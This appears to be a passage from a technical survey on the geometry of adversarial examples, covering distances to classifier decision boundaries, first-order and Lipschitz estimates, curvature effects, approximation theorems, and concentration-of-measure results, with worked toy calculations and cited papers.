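|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | l2 | 0.3/√2 = 0.212 | 0.5/√5 = 0.224 |
| l-infinity | l1 | 0.3/2 = 0.15 | 0.5/3 = 0.167 |
| l1 | l-infinity | 0.3/1 = 0.3 | 0.5/2 = 0.25 |

B is the nearest wrong class in l2 and l-infinity, but C is the nearest in l1. A's lead over C depends twice as strongly on x1 as on x2, so the smallest l1 perturbation that reaches C changes only x1. No such formula exists for l0, which is not a norm. In this example, changing one coordinate is enough to reach either class. Raising x2 above 0.6 gives B, and lowering x1 below 0.35 gives C.

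In high dimensions, the distance to the decision boundary can depend heavily on the norm. Suppose a linear classifier of 784-pixel images has a weight of +1 or −1 on every pixel and a lead of 10, which softmax turns into a probability of about 99.995%. The l2 distance is 10/28 = 0.36, while the l-infinity distance is 10/784 = 0.013, or about three of the 256 brightness levels.

### Where cross-entropy leads instead

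For target B, the penalty search with cross-entropy misses the shortest perturbation, whose length is 0.212. As the weight λ on the length falls, the solution moves away from x along a curve. At every point of this curve, the displacement from x is parallel to the direction in which the loss falls fastest at that point. For target B this direction is

(p_C − p_A, p_A + 2p_C),

where the p's are the softmax probabilities at the point.

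At (0.6, 0.3) the search direction is (−0.168, 0.943), which is almost straight up, while the shortest route to B runs diagonally along (−1, 1). The directions differ because cross-entropy also penalizes probability assigned to C. Lowering x1 takes probability from A but gives some of it to C, so the search changes x1 very little.

Suppose the curve meets the line where A and B tie at the point (s, s). There the ratio of C's probability to B's is u = e^(1−3s), and the condition on the direction becomes

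(s − 0.6)/(s − 0.3) = (u − 1)/(1 + 2u).

The solution is s = 0.544. The search therefore first reaches B's region with the perturbation (−0.056, 0.244), which is 0.251 long, 18% longer than necessary. The solution is r = 0 while λ is above 0.958, and the label changes only when λ falls below 0.835.

At a distance of 0.212 the curve is at (0.554, 0.507), where the loss is 0.961 and the label is still A. The nearest boundary point, (0.45, 0.45), is equally far from x but has a higher loss, 0.995. The score-difference loss falls fastest in the direction (−1, 1) the whole way, so following its steepest descent leads straight to (0.45, 0.45).

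The size of the detour depends on the scale of the scores. If all three toy scores are ten times as large, softmax gives C very little probability near the crossing, and the excess length drops below 0.1%.

### One gradient as an estimate

In a nonlinear network the leads no longer have fixed weights, but each has an input gradient, which plays the part of w_k near x. The first-order estimate of the boundary distance is the smallest value of

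g_k(x) / ‖∇g_k(x)‖*

over the rivals k. The gradients come from the rows of the Jacobian. The gradient of A's lead over B, for example, is A's row minus B's row.

The small network that Papernot and colleagues trained on logical AND shows how the chain rule produces these entries. Its hidden units are h1 = σ(w11·x1 + w12·x2) and h2 = σ(w21·x1 + w22·x2), where σ is the sigmoid, and its output is F = σ(v1·h1 + v2·h2). (The biases are zero.) The slope of a sigmoid with output h is h(1 − h), so

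∂F/∂x2 = F(1 − F) · [v1·h1(1 − h1)·w12 + v2·h2(1 − h2)·w22].

The formula for x1 is the same, with w11 and w21 in place of w12 and w22. For deeper networks, *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) gives the whole Jacobian as a product that alternates each layer's weight matrix with a diagonal matrix of that layer's activation slopes.

Papernot and colleagues trained the AND network on 1,000 examples that covered the four combinations of 0 and 1, and plotted ∂F/∂x2 over the whole square. The plot has a sharp ridge where the output switches from 0 to 1, and the derivative is small when either input is near 0. They conclude that inputs with small derivatives are harder to perturb into an error. This is true of their example, (1, 0), which is far from the ridge, but not in general, because the factor F(1 − F) is tiny whenever the output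 is close to 0 or 1, which can happen at points quite near the boundary.

The same factor affects the distance estimate. Take the steep stretch described earlier, where the output F rises from 0.11 at (1, 0.37) to 0.95 at (1, 0.43), and suppose that the sum inside the last sigmoid rises at a steady rate along it. The sum then goes from −2.09 to 2.94, a slope of 84, and crosses zero at x2 = 0.395, so the boundary is 0.025 away from (1, 0.37) along this line. Dividing 2.09 by 84 gives exactly this distance because the sum is linear along the line. F has the same boundary but is not linear, so dividing the gap of 0.39 between 0.11 and 0.5 by its slope of 8.2 at (1, 0.37) gives 0.047, almost twice the true distance.

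Balda and colleagues prove that no perturbation smaller than the first-order estimate can change the label of the linearised classifier. They then write that the adversarial perturbation "should have at least" this size. The proof does not cover the real network, whose boundary can be closer than the estimate.

### What bending does to the estimate

For a classifier with a circular boundary, the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary can be too large or too small. Suppose one class covers the inside of a circle of radius 1, and its lead over the other class is g(x) = 1 − ‖x‖₂². At a distance s > 0 from the centre, the gradient has length 2s and lies along the line to the nearest boundary point. The linear estimate therefore has the right direction, and any error in its length comes from the curvature of g along that line.

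| Distance from the centre | True boundary distance | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.106 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |

Inside the circle, the lead falls slowly at first and then faster, so extrapolating from the slope at the starting point overestimates the distance to the boundary. Outside, the other class leads, and its lead falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so the same extrapolation underestimates the distance.

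Yueksel (2026), in *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse*, analyses this single step in a different setting, advice to people whom a classifier has rejected. The recommended change follows the gradient for exactly the first-order distance d₁, and the question is whether it gets the person across the boundary. The distance to the actual crossing on this line, minus d₁, is approximately

κ·d₁² / (2a),

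where a is the length of the gradient and κ is the second derivative of the current class's lead along the line. If κ is positive, the lead levels off and the step stops short. If κ is negative, the step goes too far. Yueksel writes this with the opposite sign, because the score in that setting rises towards the boundary.

A rule that uses only the score and its gradient at x cannot correct for this. At (0.6, 0.3), for example, A's lead over B is 0.3 and its gradient has length 1.414. A function with this value and gradient would cross zero at distance 0.198 if its second derivative along the line were −1, and at 0.231 if it were +1. Yueksel proves that any such rule must either stop short of the crossing in the second case or overshoot it in the first by at least the gap between the two crossings. Evaluating the score once more, at distance d₁, measures most of the bend. For short steps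 and slowly changing curvature, this reduces the worst-case error from order d₁² to order d₁⁴.

The direction of the error varied greatly between datasets in Yueksel's experiments on small smooth networks. With ordinary training, the step reached the boundary for every rejected person in a German credit dataset, but for only 0.3% of those in the Adult income dataset. Across 80 models, the share of successful steps correlated at 0.985 with the share of people with favourable curvature. Curvature predicted success much less well in a deep face classifier, where the two shares differed by 35 percentage points.

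The estimate also depends on which score function the network uses, even when the boundary is the same. For the circle, 1 − ‖x‖₂ has the same boundary as 1 − ‖x‖₂², but its slope is 1 everywhere except at the centre, where it has no gradient, so it gives the exact distance everywhere else. Yueksel constructs rescalings that leave every label unchanged and make d₁ any positive number, which limits what we can conclude from a small gradient. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes defences that reduce the gradient at the training points. The resulting networks can curve sharply near those points, which makes the estimate nearly meaningless.

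So far the bending has been along the gradient, but a perturbation can also exploit bending in other directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, derive bounds for this case. They consider two classes and assume that the loss is exactly quadratic near x. Let c be the rise in loss that changes the label, G the length of the loss gradient, and ν the largest curvature in any direction, with ν positive. Let G_u be the part of the gradient that lies along that direction. Then the boundary distance lies between

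(G/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/G²) − 1) and (G_u/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/G_u²) − 1).

With c = 1, G = 1 and G_u = 0.5, the first-order estimate of the distance is 1. If ν = 4, the true distance is between 0.50 and 0.59. The two bounds agree when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature.

These formulas do not apply directly to a ReLU network, because its gradient changes only at the creases where its linear pieces meet. If no crease lies within the estimated distance of x, the estimate is exact. If one does, the derivatives at x contain no information about how the network behaves beyond that crease.

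### Two conditions at the nearest point

Suppose that p = x + r is the boundary point nearest to x in l2. As the previous section showed, p must lie at a tie. The perturbation r must also be perpendicular to the boundary at p, because otherwise another boundary point near p would be closer to x. So r is a multiple of ∇g(p), where g is the lead that reaches zero at p. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) prove this with a Lagrange multiplier in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*.

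The gradient in this condition is taken at p, not at x. In a linear classifier the two gradients are equal, so a single step is enough. In a nonlinear classifier the gradient at x may point in a different direction, so most algorithms repeat the linear step.

The perpendicularity condition requires a smooth boundary at p with a nonzero gradient. It can fail at a corner where three classes meet, such as (1/3, 1/3), the nearest point to (0.5, 0.1) for target B. It can also fail at the edge of the box. From the toy input (0.9, 0), the nearest allowed boundary point is (0.5, 0), and the perturbation (−0.4, 0) is not perpendicular to the line between A and C. In l-infinity, the minimal perturbation usually changes every entry by the same amount, so it is rarely perpendicular to the boundary.

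Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues use the two conditions to check the output of search algorithms. They call perpendicularity a necessary condition, but it is not sufficient. From the point (0.5, 0) inside the circle, both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) satisfy the two conditions. The nearest boundary point is (1, 0), at a distance of 0.5, and the farthest is (−1, 0), at 1.5.

*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) measures how sharply the boundary bends at p by the largest ball that touches p and fits inside one of the regions. This measure can be used to rule out the false candidates. Suppose a ball of radius R touches p from inside x's region, and r is perpendicular to the boundary and no longer than R. Then the ball around x that reaches p lies entirely inside the ball of radius R, so it contains no boundary point and p is the nearest. In the circle R is 1, which confirms (1, 0) but not (−1, 0). The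 test is hard to carry out in a deep network because the size of the ball depends on all of the nearby boundary, not only on its shape at p.

### A guaranteed lower bound

A limit on how steep the leads can be turns the estimate into a guarantee. A Lipschitz constant for g_k is a number L_k such that g_k never changes by more than L_k‖r‖ when the input moves by r. Then

g_k(x + r) ≥ g_k(x) − L_k‖r‖,

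which is positive whenever ‖r‖ is below g_k(x)/L_k. So the boundary distance is at least the smallest value of g_k(x)/L_k over the rivals. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) and *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) both give bounds of this form.

This guarantee is close to the first-order estimate. Raghunathan and colleagues write the change in a lead as the integral of its gradient along the line from x to x + r. It follows that the largest dual norm of the gradient anywhere in a ball is a valid Lipschitz constant for that ball. The first-order estimate instead uses the dual norm of the gradient at x. In a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, so the guarantee equals the exact distance.

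If the constant L_k holds only within a radius R of x, the guarantee is the smaller of R and g_k(x)/L_k. For the point (0.5, 0) inside the circle, the lead g_k(x) is 0.75 and the largest gradient within R has length 1 + 2R. A radius of 1 gives a guarantee of 0.75/3 = 0.25. The largest guarantee is 0.411, at R = 0.411. The true distance to the circle is 0.5, and the first-order estimate is 0.75.

A constant for the whole input space can give a much weaker guarantee. According to the 2017 paper, the output of an ideal robust classifier barely changes within large regions and changes sharply between them, so the sharp transitions alone determine this constant. For example, the AND network's output rises by 0.84 over a distance of 0.06, so its constant is at least 14. At (1, 0), the output is at most 0.5 below the threshold, so the constant can guarantee an unchanged label within a distance of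 at most 0.5/14 = 0.036. Along the edge x1 = 1, the label changes only near x2 = 0.395.

The guarantee also depends on which function the constant describes. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, gives a bound that uses one constant K for the whole vector of scores. In l2, the difference between two scores can then change by up to √2·K per unit of distance. For the toy classifier K is √3, so the guaranteed distance at (0.6, 0.3) is 0.3/√6 = 0.122, whereas separate constants for the leads give the exact distance, 0.212.

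For large networks, certification methods usually multiply the Lipschitz constants of the separate layers, as *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) describes. The product is a valid upper bound on the network's constant, but it can be far too large because it assumes that one input change has the maximum effect in every layer at once. This method gives useful guarantees mainly for networks trained to keep the constant small.

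### How the error shrinks near the boundary

The closer an input is to the boundary, the less room the scores have to bend. Yueksel proves a bound on the error of the first-order estimate d₁ itself. If the second derivatives have size at most L near x, and the gradient has length at least γ, then the estimate differs from the true l2 distance by at most

L·d₁² / (2γ).

The proof also assumes that following the gradient from the end of the step reaches the boundary within this neighbourhood. At a distance of 0.9 from the centre of the circle, L is 2 and γ is 1.59, so the bound is 0.0070, and the actual error is 0.0056. At a distance of 0.5 there is no bound, because the neighbourhood includes the centre, where the gradient is zero.

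Brau and colleagues study a different quantity, the distance t from x to the first boundary crossing along the gradient line. It requires a search along that line, but no assumption that the score is straight. Since t leads to an actual boundary point, it is never less than the true distance d. They prove that for any angle α below 45 degrees, there is a zone around the boundary in which

d ≤ t ≤ 2cos(α)·d.

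The proof combines two facts about a point x close to a smooth boundary. The gradient at x is within an angle α of the perpendicular at the nearest boundary point p, and the boundary around p lies between two parallel planes that are close together. The line through x along the gradient passes through both planes, so it must cross the boundary within the stated distance.

The theorem assumes that the function is infinitely differentiable, that the boundary is bounded, and that the gradient is nonzero everywhere on the boundary. ReLU networks do not meet the first condition, but the paper argues that a smooth function can stand in for them in practice.

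A small α requires nearly perfect gradients, while an α near 45 degrees requires a nearly flat boundary. The α that maximizes their lower bound on the zone's width gives a factor of 1.461, so d is at least 0.68·t. The guaranteed width is then 0.135 times the smallest gradient length near the boundary, divided by the largest size of the second derivatives. The guaranteed factor never falls below √2, although for a smooth boundary the actual ratio t/d approaches 1 as x approaches the boundary.

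This width is hard to compute for a real network because that requires knowing all the points near the boundary where the gradient is zero. Brau and colleagues instead estimated it from test images, and treated the shortest perturbation found by any of three search methods as the true distance to the boundary.

| Dataset | Estimated width of the zone | Average distance | Share of tested images in the zone |
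|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.59 | 1.17 | 11% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.08 | 0.26 | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.13 | 0.28 | 16% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.58 | 1.20 | 14% |

The tests used only images fairly close to the boundary, so the shares for complete test sets would be lower. The researchers then attacked the images with perturbations no longer than t/1.461, which should all fail inside the zone. A few succeeded on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The width was only estimated from a sample, so these successes do not contradict the theorem, but they mean the bound is not a guarantee for these networks.

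## What theorems say about approximation and closeness to the boundary

A network that has learned a task well should approximate some ideal set of scores. Whether this guarantees that its boundary lies close to the ideal one depends on how we measure the error. If the largest error over a ball of inputs is small compared with the ideal margin there, the label can't change anywhere in the ball. A small average error doesn't guarantee this.

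### What networks can approximate

The universal approximation theorem bounds the largest error over a set of inputs. For any continuous function F on a closed and bounded set, such as the box [0, 1]^n, and any positive number e, there is a network f with one hidden layer such that |f(x) − F(x)| ≤ e at every input x in the set. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) proved an early version for activation functions that rise from one limit to another, like the sigmoid. *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (Hornik, 1991) extended it to every continuous, bounded, nonconstant activation function.

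The ReLU is unbounded, so it needs a more general result. Leshno and Schocken (1991), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks with Non-Polynomial Activation Functions Can Approximate Any Function*, proved that the theorem holds exactly when the activation function is not a polynomial. With a polynomial activation, a network with one hidden layer of any width computes only polynomials of the same degree or lower. The biases are also necessary, because without them a network of sine units computes only functions with f(−x) = −f(x) and can't approximate a cosine.

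The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't limit the number of hidden units or the slopes of f, and it gives no method of finding the weights. Hornik proved a stronger version that covers the slopes. If the activation function is bounded and not constant, and both it and F have m continuous derivatives, then some network matches F and all its partial derivatives up to order m to within e at every input in the set.

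Popular smooth relatives of the ReLU, such as softplus and the SiLU, are unbounded, so this version doesn't cover them. *Dimension reduction for derivative-informed operator learning* (Luo, O'Leary-Roseberry and colleagues, 2025) includes them by nesting one unit inside another. If σ is such a function, then σ(b − σ(t)) is bounded for a suitable constant b, so two hidden layers of σ units can replace one hidden layer of bounded units. Adding layers that almost copy their input extends the result to deeper networks. The theorem concerns the average errors in the values and derivatives over the inputs, not the errors at the worst input.

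A smaller e normally requires a larger network, but Li, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy*, prove that a network of fixed size can match both the values and the first derivatives of any function with bounded second derivatives as closely as we like. Their network uses an unusual activation function that zigzags between 0 and 1 for positive inputs. Its size still depends on the number of inputs. Their bound on the width is 624 units for two inputs, but about 10^478 for the 784 pixels of a digit image.

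### Close scores keep the label

Suppose that every score of a network f is within e of the matching score of a target F throughout a ball around x. Suppose also that throughout this ball the target's score for class y exceeds its score for every other class k by more than 2e. Then at every input x′ in the ball,

f_y(x′) − f_k(x′) ≥ (F_y(x′) − e) − (F_k(x′) + e) > 0,

so the network gives the label y everywhere in the ball.

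For example, suppose a deep network approximates the toy classifier, with its three scores staying within 0.01 of A, B and C across the whole box. The difference between any two scores then changes by at most 0.02. At (0.6, 0.3), the toy classifier's lead for A over B is 0.3 and falls by at most √2 per unit of distance, so it stays above 0.02 within a distance of 0.28/√2 = 0.198. A's lead over C stays above 0.02 within 0.215. The network therefore can't change its label within 0.198 of this point. In the direction (−1, 1), the toy classifier's lead for B over A reaches 0.02 at a distance of 0.32/√2 = 0.226, and the network's label has changed once that distance is passed. The network's boundary distance is therefore between 0.198 and 0.226, compared with 0.212 for the toy classifier.

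Combined with universal approximation, this means that for any target with continuous scores and distant boundaries, there are networks with almost the same distances to the boundary. Using a neural network therefore does not make short distances unavoidable.

Large slopes don't imply short distances either. Take a single input and two classes, and let the target lead be F(x) = x, so that the label changes at zero. The function

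f(x) = x + e·sin(x/e²)

is within e of the target everywhere, but its slope swings between 1 − 1/e and 1 + 1/e. With e = 0.01, the slope ranges from −99 to 101. But f can be zero only where |x| ≤ 0.01, so every label change is within 0.01 of the target's own boundary. There are 65 of them in this narrow strip and none elsewhere.

At x = 0.5, the distance to the boundary of f is 0.49. The value of f at this point is 0.490 and its slope is 16.5, so the first-order estimate of the distance is 0.030. The steepest slope of f, 101, guarantees a distance of only at least 0.005. Hornik's derivative theorem implies that a network can closely approximate both f and its steep slopes. Li and colleagues note more generally that a theorem about approximating values can't simply be differentiated to give one about approximating derivatives.

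### What training controls

Training reduces the error at the training examples without checking the scores throughout a ball around each one. Test accuracy measures how often the network is right on further examples from the same source. You can't infer much from either the training error or the test accuracy about the worst input near an example. In 784 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 has a volume of about 10^(−653). If inputs were spread evenly over the box, a network could be wrong throughout such a ball around each of a billion digits, and its average error would barely change.

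The true label is also hard to approximate uniformly because it jumps. Hornik gives the example of a function that is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. A continuous score has a single value at zero, which must differ from 0 or from 1 by at least 1/2. Its largest error near the jump is therefore at least 1/2, no matter how large the network is. The average error can still be tiny, because the score can rise from 0 to 1 within a very narrow interval.

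More generally, Hornik shows that a network can match any measurable function to within e, except on a set of inputs with probability below e. The result allows these exceptional inputs to lie close to ordinary ones. But if the classes are separated by a gap, we can choose continuous target scores that cross inside it, and the guarantee for close scores applies again.

*On learning the derivatives of an unknown mapping with multilayer feedforward networks* shows that ordinary training can recover an unknown function's derivatives as well as its values. The least-squares estimates converge to both as the number of hidden units and the size of the training set increase. Luo and colleagues instead train directly on derivatives, using networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations. A simulation can supply the derivatives in that setting, but labelled photographs don't include them.

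Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, show how much the average error and the worst nearby error can differ. They study very wide networks, whose training approaches kernel regression as the width grows. Kernel regression uses a fixed function of two inputs (the kernel) to determine how much each training example affects each prediction. The network learns a smooth numerical function from N examples whose values contain random noise. The researchers measure the worst nearby error by taking the largest squared error within a distance r of each input, then averaging over inputs.

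If training stops at the right time, this error is of the order

r² + N^(−2s/(2s+n)),

where n ≥ 2 is the number of inputs and s measures the smoothness of the target. The r² term allows for how much the target itself can change within r, and the other term is the usual error from limited data. No method can achieve a better order for all targets of this kind. But if training continues until the network fits every noisy value exactly, the error is at least a constant times log(N·r^n). It then grows without limit as N increases, provided that N·r^n does too.

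The logarithm appears because a network that passes through every noisy value must reproduce the largest error nearby. Roughly N·r^n training examples lie within r of a typical input, and the square of the largest of k Gaussian errors grows like the logarithm of k. For one special kernel, Hou and colleagues prove that the ordinary average error goes to zero while the worst nearby error still diverges. In an experiment with ten noisy points and a hidden layer of 100,000 units, the fully trained network had sharp peaks at the noisy points, but the same network was smooth when training stopped early.

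These theorems hold for a fixed number of inputs and, strictly, for networks in the infinite-width limit. With 784 inputs and r = 0.5, N·r^n exceeds 1 only with more than 10^236 examples, so the lower bound is uninformative for digits unless they behave like data with far fewer dimensions. The favourable result requires s > n/2, which for 784 inputs means a target with more than 392 derivatives. The study also concerns numerical predictions, whereas in classification a peak in a class score changes the label only if it exceeds the margin.

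### Networks of a fixed size

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, argue that deep learning produces unstable classifiers even when stable ones exist. Their theorem concerns ReLU networks and two-class labellings of the box [0, 1]^n with at least two inputs. For any perturbation size ε, they construct labellings and data distributions with the following properties, which hold with probability above 1 − p once the numbers of hidden units and examples are fixed:

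- Some network of the chosen size labels every training and validation example correctly.
- Every network of that size makes a mistake within ε of at least q of the examples. A single perturbation that changes at most two input entries is enough for all q.
- Another ReLU network, of a different size, is right on every example and on every input within ε of one in l-infinity, provided that ε is small enough.

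The number of examples N, counting both training and validation data, must be at least

C·max{p^(−3), [q(m₁ + 1)(m₂ + 1)…]^(3/2)},

where m₁, m₂ and so on are the widths of the hidden layers and C is an unspecified constant. The product of the (m + 1) terms is also an upper limit on the number of linear pieces that the network can have along a straight line. So the theorem compares the amount of data with the complexity of the functions that a network of this size can compute.

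Because the second property covers every network of the chosen size, better training can't remove the instability, even if it includes perturbed examples. To avoid it, the network has to grow with the data. In practice, engineers do choose larger networks for larger datasets.

The amount of data the theorem requires rises quickly with depth. If C is 1, the theorem requires about 1,000 examples to guarantee that at least one is unstable for a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. For a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, it requires more than 3 × 10^13.

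All three properties hold together only for extremely small perturbations, because they require ε to be at most (CK/p)^(−4), where K is the size of the larger of the two sets of examples. With 60,000 training examples, p = 0.1 and C = 1, this limit is about 8 × 10^(−24), while one brightness level in a stored image is 0.004. For larger ε the second property still holds, but it uses the error-region definition, which compares the network's answer with the true label of the changed input. At that scale the true label may change near an example, so the network can make a mistake without changing its own label.

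The theorem covers uncountably many labellings and distributions, but that doesn't mean they are typical or that they include any image collection. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the methodology has to change, and they don't claim that the problem is unsolvable.

*The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, shows that the networks don't need to differ in size. It constructs data for which two networks with the same architecture both label every example correctly. One is stable at every example, and the other is unstable at nearly half of them. With 1,000 examples, the probability that at least 450 are unstable is above 99%. The weights of the two networks can be as close together as we like, so a low loss doesn't indicate which one training has found.

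This works because the construction puts many of the examples exactly on the unstable network's boundary. A tiny random change then alters the label with a probability of at least 1 − 2^(−n). The digit classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues tested were much less sensitive to random noise, so the construction is a poor model of those networks, but it does show that the loss alone can't guarantee stability. The researchers suggest that training on perturbed examples could help with this kind of data.

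### Networks that are easy to certify

Even when a network's decision boundaries are far from an input, proving it can take a lot of computation. Interval bound propagation, one of the simplest proof methods, replaces each input entry with an interval of possible values and calculates, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each result. The final interval always includes the true range of the output, but it can be much too wide because the method treats repeated quantities as independent. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, the method gives x − x the interval from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0.

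The width of the intervals depends on how the network represents its function. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) describes two ReLU networks that compute the same function, whose values on the interval [0, 1] run from 0 to 1. Interval bounds give this exact range for one network, but 0 to 1.5 for the other.

A theorem shows that for every continuous function F on a closed and bounded set and every e > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds over any box in the set are within e of F's true minimum and maximum over that box. Suppose F is the target's lead for one class over another. If F stays above e throughout an l-infinity ball in the set, which is a box, the interval bounds are enough to prove that the network's lead stays positive there.

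Baader and colleagues also apply this to existing networks. A trained network is a continuous function, so another network can match its accuracy and be certified with intervals as easily as the original can be certified with an exact method. If training fails to find such a network, either the chosen architecture is too small or the optimiser missed it.

The proof cuts F into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from small bumps placed on a grid. This is impractical for images, because even a grid with two positions per pixel has about 10^236 points for a 784-pixel image of a digit. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to the sigmoid and most other common activation functions. It also shows that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can construct such networks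 in general, even from a network that is already robust.

### Random weights predict short distances

Several theorems predict that the boundary is close to ordinary inputs, but they need assumptions about the weights or the data. Nothing discussed so far implies that it is close.

Consider a linear classifier with two classes and no bias, so that the label is the sign of w·x. The distance from x to its boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖₂, which is the length of x times the absolute cosine of the angle between w and x. The squared cosines between w and any n perpendicular directions add up to 1. If w points in a random direction, each of them therefore averages 1/n, and the distance is typically about

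‖x‖₂/√n.

This is 1.8% of the input's length for a 32-by-32 colour image, which has 3,072 entries, and 0.26% for a 224-by-224 colour image, which has 150,528 entries.

The quantity ‖x‖₂/√n is also the root mean square of the pixel values. If this is 0.5, the predicted distance to the boundary is about 0.5 at either resolution. The larger image has more entries, so a perturbation of that length, spread equally over them, changes each entry by a third of a brightness level, compared with 2.3 levels in the smaller image.

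Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, prove that deep networks with independent Gaussian weights behave in much the same way. Their networks have no biases, and the sign of a single output gives the label. For any fixed nonzero input, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, a step along the gradient line reverses the sign, and the length of this step is at most

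c·√(log(1/δ)/n)·‖x‖₂,

where c depends only on the depth. Earlier results covered two-layer networks and networks whose layers shrink rapidly.

The proof first scales the input to length √n. With high probability, the output is then at most some constant in size, and the gradient's length is at least another constant. If the function were linear, these two bounds would put the boundary within a constant distance of the input, which is tiny compared with √n. The proof then shows that the gradient changes very little within a ball much larger than that distance, even though individual ReLU units switch on and off there. This requires wide enough layers, and the narrowest ones largely determine how much the gradient changes.

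The result also holds only for networks of limited depth. If the number of layers grows like a power of the number of inputs, a random network's output is almost constant and its sign may hardly ever change. The researchers leave open what happens between these cases.

Training departs more seriously from the assumptions, because it turns the weights towards directions that separate the classes, so they are no longer random relative to the inputs. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear around their inputs. They also mention a theorem that networks that are only mildly oversized have large Lipschitz constants when they fit random data, but point out that this alone can't explain how common adversarial examples are. A function can be steep even if most inputs are far from its boundary. For example, when e is small and positive, x + e·sin(x/e²) is very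 steep in places, but all its zeros lie within e of 0.

### Concentration of measure

Other theorems make assumptions about the distribution of inputs but not about the weights. In high dimensions, many distributions have a property called concentration of measure, which means that if a set contains at least half the probability, almost every input is close to it. Mahloujifar and colleagues use this property to show that a classifier with even a small constant error rate makes mistakes near almost every input.

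Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, and the inputs are concentrated, so that more than 99% of them lie within some distance b of any set containing at least half of them. Then at least half of all inputs are within b of an error. Otherwise, more than half would be farther than b from every error, yet concentration would put more than 99% of inputs, including some errors, within b of that group, which is a contradiction. Applying concentration again, to the inputs within b of an error, shows that more than 99% of all inputs are within 2b of an error.

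When input entries are independent standard Gaussian variables, an exact inequality gives the constants. Among sets of equal probability, those on one side of a flat boundary have the slowest-growing neighbourhoods. The table gives the distance within which at least half of all inputs have a misclassified input, and compares it with the typical input length, √n.

| Error rate | Distance | Share of typical length, n = 3,072 | Share of typical length, n = 150,528 |
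|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.2% | 0.60% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 6.7% | 0.96% |
| 0.0001% | 4.75 | 8.6% | 1.2% |

For these inputs, making the classifier 10,000 times more accurate only doubles the distance, so improving accuracy is a very inefficient way to gain robustness.

The same approach works when we count changed entries. If the n entries are independent, the typical number of changes needed is at most of order √n, whatever the distribution of each entry. For 784 independent pixels and an error rate of 1%, a standard inequality shows that the average is at most about 42 pixels.

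Real pixels are far from independent because neighbouring ones usually have similar brightness. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether natural images are concentrated. They note that the results could carry over if a smooth function turned Gaussian noise into realistic images. If this function stretched distances by at most a factor L, an image would have an error within L times the distance in the table. This prediction would be strong only if L were small compared with the differences between images.

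The argument applies equally to a neural network, a decision tree, or a person who mislabels 1% of the inputs, so it can't explain why one classifier has closer boundaries than another that is equally accurate. It also uses the error-region definition and gives no limit for a classifier that makes no mistakes.

### Why random noise can miss a close boundary

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, explain why random noise fails to change a label when much smaller targeted changes succeed. In their model, the inputs from each of two classes fill a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. The centres are 2h apart, so the balls overlap almost completely when h is small. The classifier uses the flat boundary halfway between the centres.

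In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre. Most inputs are therefore about h from the boundary and on the correct side of it, despite the large overlap. The table applies the paper's bounds to evenly filled balls with h = 0.05.

| | n = 3,072 | n = 10,000 | n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, at least | 98.9% | 99.9998% | almost 100% |
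| Inputs with an error within 0.1, at least | 98.9% | 99.9998% | almost 100% |
| Chance of an error after a random change of length up to 0.5, at most | 18% | 0.39% | below 10^(−36) |

A random perturbation spreads its length over all n directions, and typically only about 1/√n of it points towards the boundary. It therefore needs a length of about d√n to have a reasonable chance of crossing a flat boundary at distance d. For a 32-by-32 colour image, this is about 55 times the length of the minimal perturbation.

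In this model, a perturbation that changes the label of one input usually changes the labels of others in the same class. When each input has 3,072 coordinates, a perturbation that pushes one random input more than 0.1 past the boundary also changes the label of another random input from the same class with probability at least 97.9%.

Sutton and colleagues looked for the same pattern in convolutional networks trained to tell apart each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For every image that a gradient-based search could push across the boundary, they tried 2,000 random perturbations at each of several lengths. Most left the label unchanged even at ten times the length of the successful targeted change. This agrees with the flat-boundary calculation, which gives a success rate below one in ten million at that length. Adding random noise during training did little to reduce the networks'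 vulnerability to targeted changes and greatly reduced their accuracy.

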